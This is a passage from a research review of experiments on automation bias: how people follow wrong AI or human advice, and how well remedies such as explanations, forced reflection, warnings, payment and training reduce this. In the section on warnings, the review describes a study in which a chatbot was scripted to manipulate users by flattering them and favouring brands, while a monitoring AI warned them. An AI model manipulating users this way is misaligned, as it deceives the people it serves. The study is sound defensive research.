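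Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure counts changes from wrong to right, and its denominator includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant, so it isn't a rate of automation bias. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it contradicted the first answer about half the time. If participants changed their answers only when contradicted, they did so in about 46% of disagreements.

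It is doubtful that the participants should have trusted themselves more. In five practice rounds, with no time limit and with feedback after each answer, they averaged 53% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. People who had just learned that they were barely better than chance had good reason to listen to an adviser described as having "extensive testing and training". The advice was no better than chance, but they had no reason to expect this from the description.

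Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how reliance changes with a person's background in AI, which they measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate what they know. In their view, complete novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

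The switching rates alone can't show that the last group relied on AI appropriately, because someone who ignores all advice also switches less. The appendix has some better evidence, because it counts only switches that turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of these switches that helped rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But few people were at the top of the index, which reached almost 0.9, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. People who know a lot about AI also differ from others in ways that a survey can't fully adjust for.

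### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their analysis of errors covered only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

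| Following wrong AI advice on easy items | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Adjusted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for the adjusted rate | 4.4% to 12.1% | 15.0% to 21.3% |

The raw rates are about half the adjusted ones, mainly because their denominators differ. Judging by the number of rounds, the 516 and 1,592 include all the easy rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. The adjusted rates cover only rounds with wrong advice and also account for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

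The adjusted comparison comes from a logistic regression, in which the coefficient for being a cadet was −0.94. This gives an odds ratio of about 0.39, so the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower than the public's. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from about 0.19 to 0.81, so the difference could be much larger or smaller. The cadets followed about 1 in 12 pieces of wrong advice, while the public followed between 1 in 5 and 1 in 6.

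The cadets may have been better at recognising wrong advice, or just more reluctant to change their minds. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably includes people who were right from the start and had no reason to change, because if only about half of the rounds had right advice, it would otherwise mean that both groups rejected nearly all of it. If it does include them, it can't show how often people refused a correction, or whether the cadets' caution made them refuse more often. The cadets' response to the adviser's description is better evidence of judgment. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

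Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT was available, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets also scored 77% in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, which is close enough to guessing to suggest that many hadn't understood the task or weren't trying hard. Adjusting for five practice answers only partly corrects for this. A fairer test would randomly assign some cadets to the training before the survey.

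### Replication and preregistration

Of these results, only the fall in "I don't know" answers has a replication that its researchers call direct. Experiment 1b repeated 1a with new people, and the no-money conditions of the next three experiments repeated the comparison with small changes. Shaw and Nave also found similar follow rates each time they used their puzzles. In the conditions without time pressure or payment, people who opened the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 80%, 75% and 80% of the time.

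These repetitions make chance an implausible explanation, but each team reused its own questions. If something about the film questions or the puzzles makes people unusually easy to mislead, it will have affected every repetition. The two teams do support each other more loosely, as conceptual replications, since both found that wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy and that access to the chatbot raised confidence.

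The comparison of cadets with the public uses the same task as the nine-country study, but it doesn't replicate that study because it takes its public sample from it and doesn't retest the curve. In its regression, AI background had no detectable relationship with following wrong advice, but the regression tested only for a straight-line relationship and would have missed a curve.

Preregistration was most useful where a prediction failed. Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that AI would weaken the effect of financial incentives, which make people more likely to say "I don't know". They found no significant weakening in any of their three tests and reported all three. Without preregistration, a team could have omitted the failed prediction and presented the incentive results as its original aim.

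It offers less support for the figures that attracted attention. The fall from 44% to 3% comes from the one experiment they did not preregister, and they describe their analyses of accuracy and confidence as exploratory. This hardly matters for effects so large, which appear in every experiment that measured them. It matters more for the nine-country curve, which rises by only five points before falling. Horowitz and Kahn predicted its shape in advance, but they gave the knowledge questions half the weight of the other two parts because participants found them difficult, so they seem to have chosen the weights after seeing the answers. The result probably doesn't depend on the weighting, since each part produces a similar curve on its own.

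### Whether chatbots mislead people more than older aids

The 80% follow rate for wrong chatbot answers is not directly comparable with the 65% rate for wrong directives in Skitka's flight simulation. Skitka's students saw every directive, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants had chosen to consult the chatbot. Losses of accuracy can be compared more directly, so the next table lists them for the chatbot experiments and two studies of older aids. It includes the estimate above for puzzles on which people opened the chatbot.

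| Aid and task | Right without aid | Right when the aid failed | Points lost | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent monitoring aid, flight simulation | 97% | 59% | 38 | 39% |
| Alerts that missed harmful medicines | 51% | 22% | 29 | 57% |
| Chatbot, film questions, no money | 28% | 9% | 18 | 67% |
| Chatbot, puzzles, all | 46% | 32% | 14 | 31% |
| Chatbot, puzzles, if opened (estimate) | 46% | 19% | 27 | 59% |

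The older aids lowered accuracy by more percentage points than the chatbots did. As a share of the right answers people would have given alone, the loss was largest on the film questions. By that measure, the loss on the puzzles was larger or smaller than with the older aids, depending on whether we count all the puzzles or only those on which people opened the chatbot. These results are not evidence that chatbots mislead people more than the older aids did.

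The table can't rule it out either, because the designs differ too much. Students in the flight simulation could see accurate gauges, and the medical students had a drug reference, whereas people who hadn't seen *Momo* had nothing on the screen to check the turtle against. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the wrong answer that people were already inclined to give, which is easier to accept than a random error. The older aids in the table also caused harm by staying silent. A chatbot usually causes harm by giving a wrong answer, so the closest comparison would be with wrong directives, but Skitka had no unaided group for those.

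The experiments suggest that having to ask the AI for its answer makes little difference. In the last film experiment, the answer appeared automatically, as an older aid's would, and "I don't know" answers still fell to 1%. But from Experiment 1b onwards, Marcoccia's participants saw a short recorded text and couldn't question it, so these results don't show what a longer conversation would do. To find out whether chatbots are more misleading, researchers could give people the same wrong answers and randomly vary whether they come as a plain label, a short text or a conversation.

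## Comparisons between AI advice and human advice

Most of the experiments described so far gave people wrong advice from a machine but never from a person. They can show that wrong advice does harm, but not that people follow it because a machine gave it. The cleanest way to test this is to give everyone the same advice, tell some of them it comes from an AI and the rest that it comes from a person, and compare how the two groups act.

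### X-ray advice under two labels

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran a preregistered experiment of this kind with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays, a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two patients. Human experts prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the suggestions came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and told the others that they came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both advisers as performing as well as experts.

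Physicians often accepted wrong advice under either label. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28% accepted neither, so they followed about 50% of the wrong advice overall. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% accepted neither, so they followed about 62%. Nobody made diagnoses without advice, so these rates include mistakes that physicians would have made anyway.

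The label made no statistically significant difference to accuracy in either group, but the standard errors are too large to rule out a moderate effect. One label could have roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. Radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it carried the AI label, but this lower opinion had no detectable effect on their diagnoses.

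Gaube and colleagues also report that some physicians are consistently susceptible to wrong advice and others consistently critical of it. But each person received only two wrong suggestions, which is too few to show this. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each one, about 25% would accept both and 25% neither, which is close to what happened.

### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

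A larger, preregistered experiment did find an effect of the label, but only for one kind of error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10, supposedly by either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers were told which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out. The exercise had four correct answers for some teachers, which made 5 too harsh, and only one for the others, which made 5 too generous.

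| Suggested grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average distance from fair grade, colleague label | Average distance from fair grade, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |
| Average of the two | – | 1.66 | 1.70 |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought an AI had assigned the grade. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjustment for differences between teachers, it was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or the 22% reported in the paper's abstract. When the grade was too generous, teachers corrected more of the error if they thought an AI had assigned it, but the difference was not significant (adjusted interval −0.63 to 0.41). If the two kinds of error were equally common, attributing the grade to an AI would make almost no difference overall.

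Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, presents the result for harsh grades as a general finding about trust, but teachers rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one in both cases. Goulas and colleagues say the harsh-grade result arose because the AI label raised teachers' opinion of the grader's competence. That is hard to reconcile with their report elsewhere that teachers thought the AI less able than a colleague. The teachers also gave their opinions after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying that choice.

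Under both labels, the errors that teachers left in place were much larger than the difference between the labels. The suggested grade was three points from the fair grade, and teachers who thought a colleague had given it still graded 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the fair grade on average. Not all of this gap can be attributed to the suggestion, because some teachers might have chosen a grade other than the "fair" one anyway, and no group graded the work without a suggestion.

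### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran similar tests in public administration. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, alongside other evidence that contradicted it. They did not follow the algorithm's prediction significantly more than the expert's.

The content of the advice mattered more than its source. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again with no significant difference between algorithm and expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They didn't find it in their third experiment, which they ran with Dutch civil servants soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. The civil servants may have been unusually alert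 to discrimination, or the earlier result may not be robust.

*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) followed up this work with 260 people who reviewed an algorithm's scores for job applicants. About 60% of those who received racially biased scores did not notice the bias when asked about it. Even so, participants changed biased scores more often than unbiased ones, so some corrected individual scores without recognising the pattern. People with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were more likely to miss the bias. The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether participants would have noticed the same bias in a colleague's scores.

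If selective adherence is real, human reviewers might catch most of an algorithm's errors but accept those that match their own prejudices, and an average follow rate can hide this weakness.

### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists studied how people take advice from one another long before AI advice was common. They usually find that people give it too little weight. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way from their own estimate towards someone else's, which is a "weight of advice" of 0.30 to 0.35. When the adviser is a randomly chosen person, the best weight is generally 0.5.

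To see why, suppose that two people's errors are independent and have the same variance, σ². If one of them gives the other's estimate a weight of w, the variance of the final error is:

[(1 − w)² + w²]σ²

If a person and an adviser make independent, unbiased estimates with the same error variance σ², giving the advice weight w produces an expected squared error of (w² + (1 − w)²)σ². This error is smallest at w = 0.5, where it is 0.5σ². At w = 0.3 it is 0.58σ², so someone who moves 30% of the way towards the advice still gets 84% of the possible improvement. Giving one equally accurate adviser somewhat too little weight therefore reduces accuracy only slightly.

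Giving advice too little weight does more harm when the adviser is better. If the advice is the average of n people's independent estimates, the best weight is n/(n + 1), which is over 0.99 for a few hundred people. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 earlier participants. The true weight was 164 pounds. Participants gave this advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people.

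Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. Both groups would have done better to move almost all the way to the advice, so the participants who relied more on the "algorithm" weren't overrelying on it. They underused the advice less than the other group did.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm appreciation seems to contradict a better-known finding, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of worse human judgment. The term is associated with experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015. As Logg and colleagues describe them, participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average than the human forecasters, and they were more forgiving of human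 mistakes. But participants in the control groups chose the algorithm more often than the human.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Dietvorst's control groups and Logg's participants both favoured the algorithm, and the Dietvorst participants who saw it fail turned away from it. Later researchers have often cited the 2015 paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general, which it does not show.

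Most attempts to repeat the two findings have been conceptual replications. Logg's team found the same preference for algorithms in preregistered experiments on song popularity and romantic attraction. In three preregistered experiments with 1,500 people, another team also found that people relied more on algorithms than on other people's answers. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2022), when participants had to delegate a decision completely, 66% preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones. When participants could adjust the recommendations, they changed the algorithm's less than the human's. This is some of the clearest evidence for a bias specific to machines.

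The evidence on aversion is more mixed. Logg and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which people also turned away from an algorithm after it erred, and a 1999 study in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing its errors. A later forecasting experiment gave participants one bad piece of advice from either an algorithm or a person. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, aversion to the algorithm did not rise immediately. Over the following rounds, participants' use of the algorithm's advice grew more than their use of the human's.

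The adviser's description can reverse the preference between AI and human advice. In their aircraft survey, Horowitz and Kahn described an AI and a human analyst in identical words. Participants changed their answers most often for the human when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. In the later comparison by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human one. The young public sample did so in 12.1% and 11.1% of cases, respectively. Neither difference was significant.

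People can infer from a label how accurate an adviser is likely to be. Participants in Logg's first experiment could sensibly expect an algorithm to estimate weights better than a group of strangers, so some of their preference for the algorithm may have been reasonable. Gaube's team described both advisers as equal to experts, which removed much of this reason to prefer one. To isolate a bias towards machines, researchers need to tell participants how accurate each adviser is and check that they believe it.

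### When people reject good advice

Expertise can make people less willing to use an algorithm. In another of Logg's experiments, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on an algorithm's advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the predictions as independent of their own information.

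In a field experiment on recruiting teachers, fully automated screening with GPT-4 raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points. Giving human evaluators the same model as an assistant did not improve hiring success, and the evaluators frequently overrode its recommendations. These results are consistent with the reluctance to use good advice that Cabitza and colleagues found among clinicians.

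Experienced quiz players came much closer to using AI well in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). The experiment paired 23 players, in nine teams, with AI systems that other people had built for the competition. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs, and then gave a final answer. The teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. An AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time.

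Gor and colleagues report that when a team was wrong and an AI offered the right answer, the team missed the chance to be helped 3.9% of the time. They also report that the AIs misled the teams in 1.7% of the cases where the team started with the right answer. This second percentage has a broader denominator, since it includes cases where both AIs were also right and could not have misled the team.

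| Cases per 1,000 questions | Opportunities counted | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Team wrong, at least one AI right | 384 | 15 missed chances |
| Team right, whatever the AIs answered | 428 | 7 right answers abandoned |

The teams therefore missed help about twice as often as the AIs misled them, but this doesn't show that they were more prone to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. If at least one AI was wrong in 44% of the cases where the team began right, the teams would have abandoned 3.9% of the right answers that were at risk, the same rate at which they missed help.

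Both rates are low partly because the teams had no first answer, or weren't confident in it, in about half of all cases, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. They did far worse when one AI repeated their own wrong answer, missing 64.5% of their chances to be helped. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But independent players rarely give the same wrong answer to an open question, so it was reasonable to treat agreement as a sign that an answer was right. In the decisions the researchers coded, teams that followed the AIs when both gave the same answer were right every time.

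The same players made a different mistake when deciding whether an AI could answer without their approval. They could mute an AI that kept getting questions wrong, but 73% of their muting decisions came later than the best moment. This is a demanding standard because finding the best moment requires knowing all the later questions and answers. Still, the result shows that people can rely too little on an AI in one part of a task and too much in another.

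### Choosing a remedy when human advice misleads too

Wrong AI advice that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis harms the patient even if wrong human advice would have misled the doctor just as often. But only making people more suspicious of AI may not prevent this harm. Gaube's radiologists already had a lower opinion of the AI's advice than of human advice, and this did not protect them from its errors. More suspicion could also make people reject more good advice, which experts already often do.

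The cause may instead be that people see a suggested answer before they have worked out their own. Gaube and colleagues suggest that an early suggestion can lead physicians to look for evidence that supports it. If so, changing when advice appears, or how easily people can check it, would make more sense than warning them about AI. These changes might also reduce the harm from a colleague's mistaken advice.

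Replacing an AI with a human adviser wouldn't necessarily reduce errors either, because the human may be wrong more often. If reviewers accept half of all wrong advice, whether it comes from a person or an AI, an adviser that is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 would leave 2.5 errors uncorrected, while one that is wrong in 10 would leave 5.

Still, AI could do more harm than human advisers even if people treat each piece of advice the same way regardless of its source. Gaube et al. note that physicians usually ask a colleague only after reviewing a case themselves, and can then discuss it. An AI can offer a suggestion on every case before the physician has looked at it, and one fault in a widely used system can produce the same mistake in many hospitals. Experiments that change only the advice's label hold these differences constant, so they can't measure the harm those differences cause.

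## Experiments on reducing overreliance

A remedy can reduce acceptance of wrong advice by helping people tell wrong advice from right, or by making them suspicious of all advice. These effects look the same in an experiment that reports only what people did when the AI was wrong. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and that without a remedy people accept 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones.

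| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 78 |
| General distrust | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| Better discrimination | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |

Both remedies cut the follow rate from 70% to 50%, but general distrust costs four right answers and better discrimination gains four.

If the AI is right with probability a, a remedy that lowers acceptance of right advice by one percentage point has to lower acceptance of wrong advice by a/(1 − a) points to break even. That is 4 points for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 19 points for one that is right 95% of the time. A remedy that helps people use a poor AI can therefore do harm with a good one. The required reduction is smaller if accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one. It is larger if the question has more than two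 possible answers, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may then choose another wrong one.

### Explanations

An AI's explanations are supposed to help people notice bad reasoning and reject answers based on it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people recruited online. One of its three tasks used the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. In the other two, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each could potentially correct the other's mistakes.

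People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone, a rare case of synergy. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer added nothing, with accuracy at 88%. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Khanna's medical students showed the same pattern. The explanations made people trust the AI more in general, which, like general distrust, didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

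The book reviews were an exception, as explanations raised people's accuracy by 5% on the ones the AI got wrong. Bansal's team suggests that most people could spot those mistakes themselves and came to rely on the AI less because they learned the right answer after each review. The team also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

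*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that such explanations fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

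Highlighting the route made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the largest mazes, but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because following them was laborious. The team preregistered the main comparisons and replicated the benefit in large mazes with 114 new participants. The claim that explanations help only when the task is hard is less certain, because the estimated effect in medium mazes was about half as big as in large ones and the margins of error overlapped.

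In an exploratory test, the highlighted route changed colour after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. But only 15 people saw this version, and the colour change comes close to telling people that the AI is wrong.

Highlighting raised overall accuracy in the large mazes, so it seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones rather than made them distrust the AI in general. But the researchers had paired every wrong answer with a visibly wrong explanation. A chatbot that gets a diagnosis wrong may support it with reasons that contain no visible error. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found a similar benefit in two other tasks that are easy to check, finding the shortest path through a network (264 people) and correcting spelling and grammar (210 people). The researchers had hoped that partial explanations would make people think for themselves,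 but full explanations reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more.

### Forced reflection

The best-known alternative is to make people think before they accept advice. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing functions, and doctors and pilots already use some, such as checklists. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with AI advice. Participants had to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer.

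The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right on three-quarters of the questions. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows.

| Choice of ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same as the AI's, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
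| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forced reflection recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also used right advice less. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the results the same way. The estimated 5-point loss in accuracy when the advice was right is imprecise, and the true loss could be zero. If the estimate is correct, forced reflection would leave overall accuracy unchanged with an AI that was right about 79% of the time, and lower it by about 4 points with one that was right 95% of the time.

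The result also depends on what counts as accepting advice. Participants had to choose an ingredient to remove and a replacement for it. For the two choices together, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

Buçinca and colleagues emphasize a trade-off in which people least liked the designs that most reduced their overreliance. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). But their ratings of trust and preference did not differ significantly between the two kinds of design, so the evidence that people disliked the forcing designs is weaker than the evidence that those designs reduced overreliance. The added time is more certain, at least for the version with a delay. Someone who reviews 200 cases a day would spend an hour and 40 minutes waiting.

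People who enjoy mental effort seemed to gain more from forced reflection, which could widen the gap between them and other people, but the difference depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the share of complete decisions that were correct rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy mental effort and from 3% to 6% among the rest. The two groups gained about equally on the choice of ingredient alone.

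Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which forced reflection did not protect people from a biased AI. The paper's own experiment, described below, found no benefit from making people write a reply to a warning. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, cites work suggesting that forced reflection can make automation bias worse.

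### Answering before seeing the advice

Organisations could easily require one of Buçinca's three designs, in which people answer before seeing the AI's answer. This ensures that a person has looked at the case before the AI can direct their attention. It also leaves a record of how often reviewers abandon right answers, which an employer could use to monitor reviewers.

Evidence that answering before seeing the AI's advice improves decisions is limited. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between their three designs, and had too few participants to rank them. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who did this made better decisions. The clinicians in Cabitza's simulations, who also answered first, abandoned few correct answers but rejected most corrections.

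Suppose a clinician with those habits is initially right on 70 cases out of 100, the AI is right on 80, and their errors are independent. The AI gives wrong advice on 14 of the cases the clinician had right, and the clinician switches to a wrong answer on two or three of them. The AI gives right advice on 24 of the cases the clinician had wrong, but the clinician corrects only eight. The clinician ends up with about 75 or 76 right answers, better than working alone but worse than copying the AI. Cabitza's team did not test a group that saw the advice immediately, so it is unclear how much of this reluctance to change answers came from answering first.

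The procedure also removes one of the main reasons for using an AI, because a reviewer who has to work through every case before seeing the advice saves no time, and may spend more when the advice differs from their own answer. The procedure may be worth it for a cancer diagnosis, but for the invoices in the earlier example it would cost more than the errors it prevented.

### Warnings and flags

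*AI Watchdog* tested whether warnings during a conversation help people resist manipulation. In a preregistered experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without any protection, people made the choice the chatbot promoted 71.7% of the time. When a second AI monitored the conversation and warned them in real time, the figure fell to 53.7%.

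The same warning had no detectable effect when people had to write a reply to it. Briefing them about manipulation before they started did not significantly help either. These results are a reason to doubt that added effort increases protection, but they do not show that the extra steps are useless, because an experiment with 30 people in each group could have missed smaller benefits.

The experiment measured compliance only with manipulative recommendations, so it cannot show whether the warnings also put people off good ones. The second AI took over much of the task of telling good advice from bad, and it matched the script about 80% of the time during the study. If it also warned about sound advice, people would have to decide when to believe the warnings.

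A simpler change is to make the AI describe a case without telling people what to do. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. They showed no bias when they worked alone. Recommendations from a biased AI made both groups more likely to send the police when the case involved an African-American or Muslim man. When a biased AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions remained unbiased.

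Using a flag is one of the few remedies that researchers have tried on a large group of clinicians. Its weakness is that it also gives people less to follow when the AI is right. If everyone ignored the flag, it would not bias their decisions, but it would not help them either.

### Accountability

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to check it first. Marcoccia and colleagues report that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced overreliance and commission errors in a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had earlier reported a benefit among people who saw themselves as accountable.

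Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on some of the pilots in their 1998 cockpit study, but this did not significantly change performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data. Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Imposed accountability may also add little for professionals who are already responsible for their passengers' lives.

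The same small group of researchers produced all of these results. Wilkins notes in a later thesis that there is little research on accountability between people and automation. What people are accountable for probably also matters. The judges and lawyers in the Canadian survey liked prediction tools partly because the tools reduced their own professional risk. If an organisation punishes staff for mistakes they make by overriding its software, but not for mistakes they make by following it, accountability could increase overreliance.

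### Paying for accuracy

Financial incentives are useful to study because researchers can vary them precisely. In the three "I don't know" experiments where Marcoccia and colleagues put money at stake, payment raised accuracy among people with access to the AI from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. People without the AI still did much better, at between 27% and 33%. Payment narrowed the gap between the two groups by about a tenth in the first experiment and about a third in the other two.

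Paid participants also consulted the AI less when they had a choice. In the first experiment, for example, they asked for its answer on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without the payment. Since nearly all the AI's answers were wrong, anyone who used it less was likely to score better, whether or not they could tell which answers were bad. Payment also gave participants a reason to look for the answer elsewhere, and the team didn't record whether they did.

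The maze experiments are a somewhat better test because the AI was usually right. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when each correctly solved maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. This fits their view that people check when it is worth the effort. Shaw and Nave's participants also followed fewer wrong chatbot answers when they were paid, but they also received feedback then, so the two effects cannot be separated.

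An experiment on fake news shows that incentives can make people more distrustful in general. According to the Harvard Graduate School of Education, researchers Lu and Schneider offered some people a chance to win $250 for judging headlines accurately. These people were no better than an unpaid group at spotting false headlines, and worse at recognising true ones. People who had both the incentive and an AI's analysis did better than the unpaid group, so motivated people needed information to improve their judgements.

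### Training and exposure to failures

The easiest remedy would be to tell people about automation bias. Skitka tested this in the flight simulation that compared individuals with pairs. One group was told that they could check the aid's directives, a second was told that they must, and a third was told that they must and was also given an explanation of omission and commission errors.

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
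|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, and here is why | 2.59 |

None of the training changed the number of omission errors, and displaying the word "Verify" with each directive had no effect on either type of error. Skitka reports that the third group followed significantly fewer wrong directives than each of the others, but the published spreads support only the difference from the first group. With 32 individuals or pairs in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 0.4 to 2.1 directives. The interval for the difference from the second group is about −0.2 to 1.7, which includes zero. Ordering people to check and explaining why probably helps, but the experiment does not establish that doing both helps more than the order alone.

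Letting people experience failures may work better than describing them, but only for the types of failure they experience. Bahner's trainees became warier of the alarms that had failed, but not of the aid's diagnoses. A training programme would therefore have to include every important type of failure, and nobody can list those in advance for a general-purpose chatbot.

The evidence for longer courses is no better. Physicians who took the 20-hour course in Qazi's trial were still sometimes misled by ChatGPT's errors, and the trial could not show whether the course helped. Research on training clinicians to avoid mental shortcuts, without any AI, has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial in which mental health professionals made more accurate diagnoses after training to recognise the errors these shortcuts cause, and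 another study in which similar training did not reduce medical students' errors. The successful trial used cases written to provoke the errors that the training covered.

### How well researchers have tested each remedy

None of these experiments followed people through their ordinary work, so the ratings below concern performance in simulations and online tasks.

| Remedy | Effect on use of right advice | Independent replication | Tests on experts | Evidence that it helps |
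|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that are hard to check | Raise it, along with use of wrong advice | Yes, of the lack of discrimination | Medical students | Poor |
| Explanations that expose errors at a glance | Probably no loss | Yes, in other simple tasks | None | Moderate, for tasks that allow them |
| Forced reflection | Probably lowers it | Mixed, with failures | Little | Weak |
| Answering first | May lower it | No clear case | Clinicians, but with no comparison group | Weak |
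| Warnings during a conversation | Unknown | None | None | Promising, from one small experiment |
| Flags instead of recommendations | Unknown | None | 438 clinicians | Promising, from one experiment |
| Accountability | Unknown | None clear | Pilots, with no significant effect | Mixed |
| Payment for accuracy | Unclear | Yes, by three teams | None | Moderate for less overreliance, weak for discrimination |
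| Training about the bias | Unknown | None clear | Physicians, but with no untrained group | Weak |
| Exposure to failures | Unclear | None clear | None | Weak, and specific to the failure |

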